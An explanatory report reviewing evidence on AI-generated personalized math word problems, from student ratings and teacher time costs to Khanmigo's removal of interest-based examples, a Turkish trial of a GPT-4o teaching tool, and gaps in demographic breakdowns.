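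Students who know a problem's subject can sometimes correct its errors. For *‘Personalized’ Learning in Math Has Proved Elusive and Overhyped*, Klein (2026) interviewed Leslie Brown, an Arkansas teacher testing a tool that Walkington is developing. Brown's students told her that a problem about Marvel superheroes was wrong about how Thor's hammer works. Pupils in Karachi could similarly correct a problem about an egg hunt at Eid, but children who don't celebrate Eid would have no reason to doubt it.

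Readers can easily catch some errors without knowing the topic. Walkington's examples in Klein's article include a concert at 400 decibels, which is physically impossible, and an Olivia Rodrigo show with an audience of nine. Walkington has had some success using a second AI tool to check problems for realism. Problems that are possible but pointless are harder to fix, such as finding how many pins a concert audience is wearing after three minutes and after five.

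### How students rated the results

The students weren't very interested in the personalized problems. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave 53 of them an average of 2.46 for how interesting they were and 2.53 for how well they matched the students' interests. Just over half of the ratings were 1 or 2. In written comments from a smaller group, students called a problem uninteresting 243 times and interesting 163 times.

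These ratings are consistent with the preferences in *EDUMATH*, because a student can prefer a problem about Superman to one about milk bottles and still rate it two out of five. Walkington and colleagues had no control group that rated the original problems, so even 2.46 could be higher than the rating students would give ordinary homework.

The comments suggest why many problems didn't appeal to students. Students often wanted a particular game, app or animal, and references that pleased some put off others, such as those who didn't play Roblox. The teachers were choosing for whole classes, so they had to guess what most students would like.

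The teachers also tried to choose topics that would suit different genders, which risks replacing a student's interests with a stereotype. The project reduced this risk by usually offering two versions of a problem and letting each student choose. A girl could choose the sports version even if the teacher hadn't expected her to. Asking a model for "a problem for girls" would have removed that choice.

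### Four minutes per problem

Personalizing one problem took about four minutes and 3.9 requests on average. The fastest teacher averaged two minutes and the slowest five and a half. At the average rate, a second version of a ten-problem assignment would take 40 minutes. The researchers had hoped for four versions of every problem but dropped the plan because the work took too long.

It isn't clear whether ChatGPT made the teachers faster, because nobody timed them doing the same work without it. The closest comparison is Walkington's estimate in Education Week (2012) that writing a personalized version of a problem took five to 10 minutes, but that came from pilot studies with different problems. The teachers using ChatGPT also had to explain their decisions to researchers as they worked, which probably slowed them down. ChatGPT may save a few minutes per problem, but the evidence is weak.

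More requests didn't reliably produce better problems. Ratings seemed highest for problems that took three to five requests, though the differences were small. Teachers may have needed more requests for difficult problems, which students might have disliked anyway.

Correcting for bias would add to these four minutes. A teacher has to keep a record across a whole term's worksheets to know whether the struggling characters share a background, and none of the seven teachers had to do that.

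### Problems that students help to write

Letting students choose the names and topics avoids the need to guess what suits them. Carnegie Learning, a US company that makes mathematics software, tried this with a chatbot that asked students about their interests and what to call the characters. After six exchanges, it wrote a problem at the student's level. Students could also suggest revisions. *An Ethical and Equitable Vision of AI in Education* (Noakes, Shell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company particularly wanted the problems to reflect the interests of Black, Latino and low-income students.

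Digital Promise's *What We’re Learning About AI’s Potential—And Limits—for Personalizing Educational Content* reports early findings that the sense of belonging in mathematics "increased somewhat" among students who engaged with the chatbot. Preliminary results also showed a gain in mathematical proficiency. The post doesn't give the number of students or the size of either gain, and its writers include leaders of the company. Students who chose to keep talking to the chatbot may already have been more interested in mathematics.

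Letting students name the characters removes one source of bias, because the model can't default to Sarah for the star and Maria for the student who needs help. Digital Promise notes that it also avoids the impression of bias that random names can give. But the model still writes the plot, and a student who supplies two names may not decide which character needs help.

Letting a chatbot talk to students carries other risks. Carnegie Learning's project was one of 28 that the Gates Foundation funded, and Noakes and colleagues report that another team in the program withdrew a chatbot after it reinforced a student's belief that they were bad at mathematics. Carnegie Learning limited its chatbot to gathering information and writing the problem, but several of the teams found that the models of early 2024 often wrote incoherent word problems.

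### Why Khanmigo stopped using students' interests

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, removed a similar feature from its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students could enter up to 10 interests for the tutor to use in its explanations. For example, it might use stitch counts to explain an unknown number in algebra to a student who knits.

Kristen DiCerbo, the organization's chief learning officer, gave Klein several reasons for the change. The personalized replies took longer, and students' use dropped sharply when they had to wait more than five seconds. References to basketball or *Stranger Things* also didn't appear to improve students' understanding or engagement. DiCerbo suspects that many of the links were contrived and that students noticed. She also thinks education should introduce young people to interests they don't have yet.

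The delay makes the engagement result harder to interpret. If students liked the references but left because the tutor was slow, the two effects could have canceled out. Khan Academy thought a technical fix for the delay might be possible, so its decision also depended on the lack of visible learning gains. Klein's article gives no figures for learning gains, so readers can't tell a small benefit from none.

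DiCerbo's last reason resembles Bishop's case for stories as windows onto other people's lives. But Khan Academy's experience doesn't show whether to localize problems, because a student who likes basketball doesn't need a reference to it to understand a problem, but may need a familiar currency to understand a price.

### Teachers with an AI assistant in Turkey

Another experiment tested teachers' access to AI rather than any particular exercise. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (June 2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers in a chain of Turkish schools either to receive an AI teaching tool or to carry on as usual. The researchers adapted the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, to Turkey's national curriculum. Some teachers who received it also got weekly reminders to use it.

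Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that researchers followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high school students for 10 weeks in spring 2025. Edutopia's *Using AI for Lesson Planning* reports more than 500 teachers and about 14,000 students. The smaller figures may cover only the teachers in the final analysis. If so, many teachers dropped out, and the result would depend on whether similar teachers left each group.

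Students whose teachers received the tool found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average exam results didn't change. But Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, reports that among students of lower-performing teachers, achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183.

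The teachers mostly used the tool to produce lecture notes, homework and exams. The median conversation contained two requests from the teacher, which suggests that many accepted the output with little revision. Sungu told Barshay that teachers may lose their personal voice when they use such material. The control group could use other AI tools, so the experiment compares access to this tool with whatever teachers chose for themselves. A comparison with teachers who used no AI might have found a larger effect.

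The trial provides almost no evidence about bias, because the researchers didn't analyze the materials or observe the lessons. The exercises might have repeated the same few names and family situations, or they might have been more varied than the teachers' own. Either could have made students lose interest, or the cause could have been something else. The drop in motivation is a reason to be careful with unedited AI material in general, but it doesn't measure the effect of stereotyped examples.

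### Changing the story or changing the work

Dan Meyer, who works on mathematics teaching at the education company Amplify, doubts that giving word problems new stories can achieve much. In *Generative AI is Best at Something Teachers Need Least*, he had GPT-4o make two worksheets on ratios, one with general examples and one about baseball. A student succeeds on both by getting the same answers as everyone else. "The problem with word problems isn't the words, it's the work," he writes. He would rather give everyone the same question and let students put something of themselves into the answer.

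Most of the results fit the first half of this argument. Students in *EDUMATH* preferred the customized problems but didn't solve more of them, and Khan Academy saw no clear gain. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed research on AI in education and concluded that a better experience with AI often doesn't lead to better learning.

But the evidence for personalization is stronger than Meyer suggests when he calls it fragile "at best". Walkington and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis in which it improved both interest and learning, and the algebra trial from before AI found gains that lasted after the personalized problems ended. That trial tested a much stronger form of personalization than a worksheet that merely mentions baseball.

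One of Meyer's own examples also counts against his argument. In the 2024 study he cites, some students came to enjoy mathematics less, but they were writing problems about popular culture themselves, which is closer to the personal work he recommends than to a chatbot changing a problem's story.

In Carnegie Learning's trial, students chose the names and topics for the problems, then commented on the result. If the gain in proficiency is real, it could come from the familiar setting or from helping to write the problem, so the trial can't settle the disagreement.

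One example of changing the work is a lesson by Al Rabanera, a California teacher in Klein's article. He asked a language model for material on the job market, which his students cared about, and it supplied federal data on education, gender and weekly income. The students had to find themselves in the data and justify their estimates. One girl asked whether she would be paid less because of her gender. A count of stereotypes might include a worksheet in which women earn less, but here the inequality was the subject of the lesson, and students could question it.

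Even if Meyer is right that a better story helps very little, a worse story could still do harm. Adding baseball to a clear problem gives a student no new information, but a student who doesn't know what a tip is may be unable to solve a problem that doesn't explain it. Meyer's argument is about changes like adding baseball, and it doesn't cover what students learn about other people from the roles in a story.

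### Averages that can hide a group

None of these results comes with a breakdown that would show whether the problems suited some groups better than others.

| Study | Background of the students | Results by race, language, income or culture |
|---|---|---|
| *EDUMATH* | Averages for each school | None |
| Walkington and colleagues | Race and gender for some of the students | None; the ratings combine all students |
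| Carnegie Learning | The tool was meant especially for Black, Latino and low-income students | None in Digital Promise's account |
| Khanmigo | Not reported | None |
| Sungu and colleagues | Family income not measured, according to Kirschner | None reported; the splits are by teachers' past performance and AI use |

A problem's setting can help one group of students and hurt another. In the Delhi experiment, a concrete setting raised working children's accuracy by 8 points and lowered other children's by 5. Across equal numbers of both, the average gain would have been 1.5 points, and the setting might have seemed hardly to matter. The similar solve rates in *EDUMATH* could also average out opposite effects, although nothing suggests that they do.

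The samples were also too small for useful breakdowns by demographic group. School 1 was 22.5% Hispanic, so its 82 fourth graders would include about 18 Hispanic students if they were typical of the school. Walkington and colleagues had more students but only seven teachers, so a difference between groups could easily come from who taught them.

These studies also leave out the main comparison, between students given AI-written problems with skewed names and roles and students given the same problems with balanced ones. The closest is an earlier trial that Carnegie Learning announced in 2022. Its software put first names that were common in students' own schools into their word problems, to see whether this increased their sense of belonging. This tests omission directly, but it did not involve a language model, and the announcement gave no results.

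A suitable trial would be practical on the same kind of software. THE Journal's *IES, Carnegie Learning Study Exploring the Use of AI to Help Students* (2024) describes a trial of more than 116,000 middle school students on such software. It compared word problems that ChatGPT and people had revised for readability. A trial of that size could give half the students a model's default names and roles and the other half balanced ones, keeping the numbers and wording the same. A group that made up a tenth of the students would have about 5,800 members in each half, enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations within the group if the software randomized students individually.

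Such a trial should measure students' sense of belonging as well as their scores, and run for at least a school year. It would also have to include the students whom the stories portray well, because they might learn the same mathematics from both sets of problems but form different ideas about who usually needs help.
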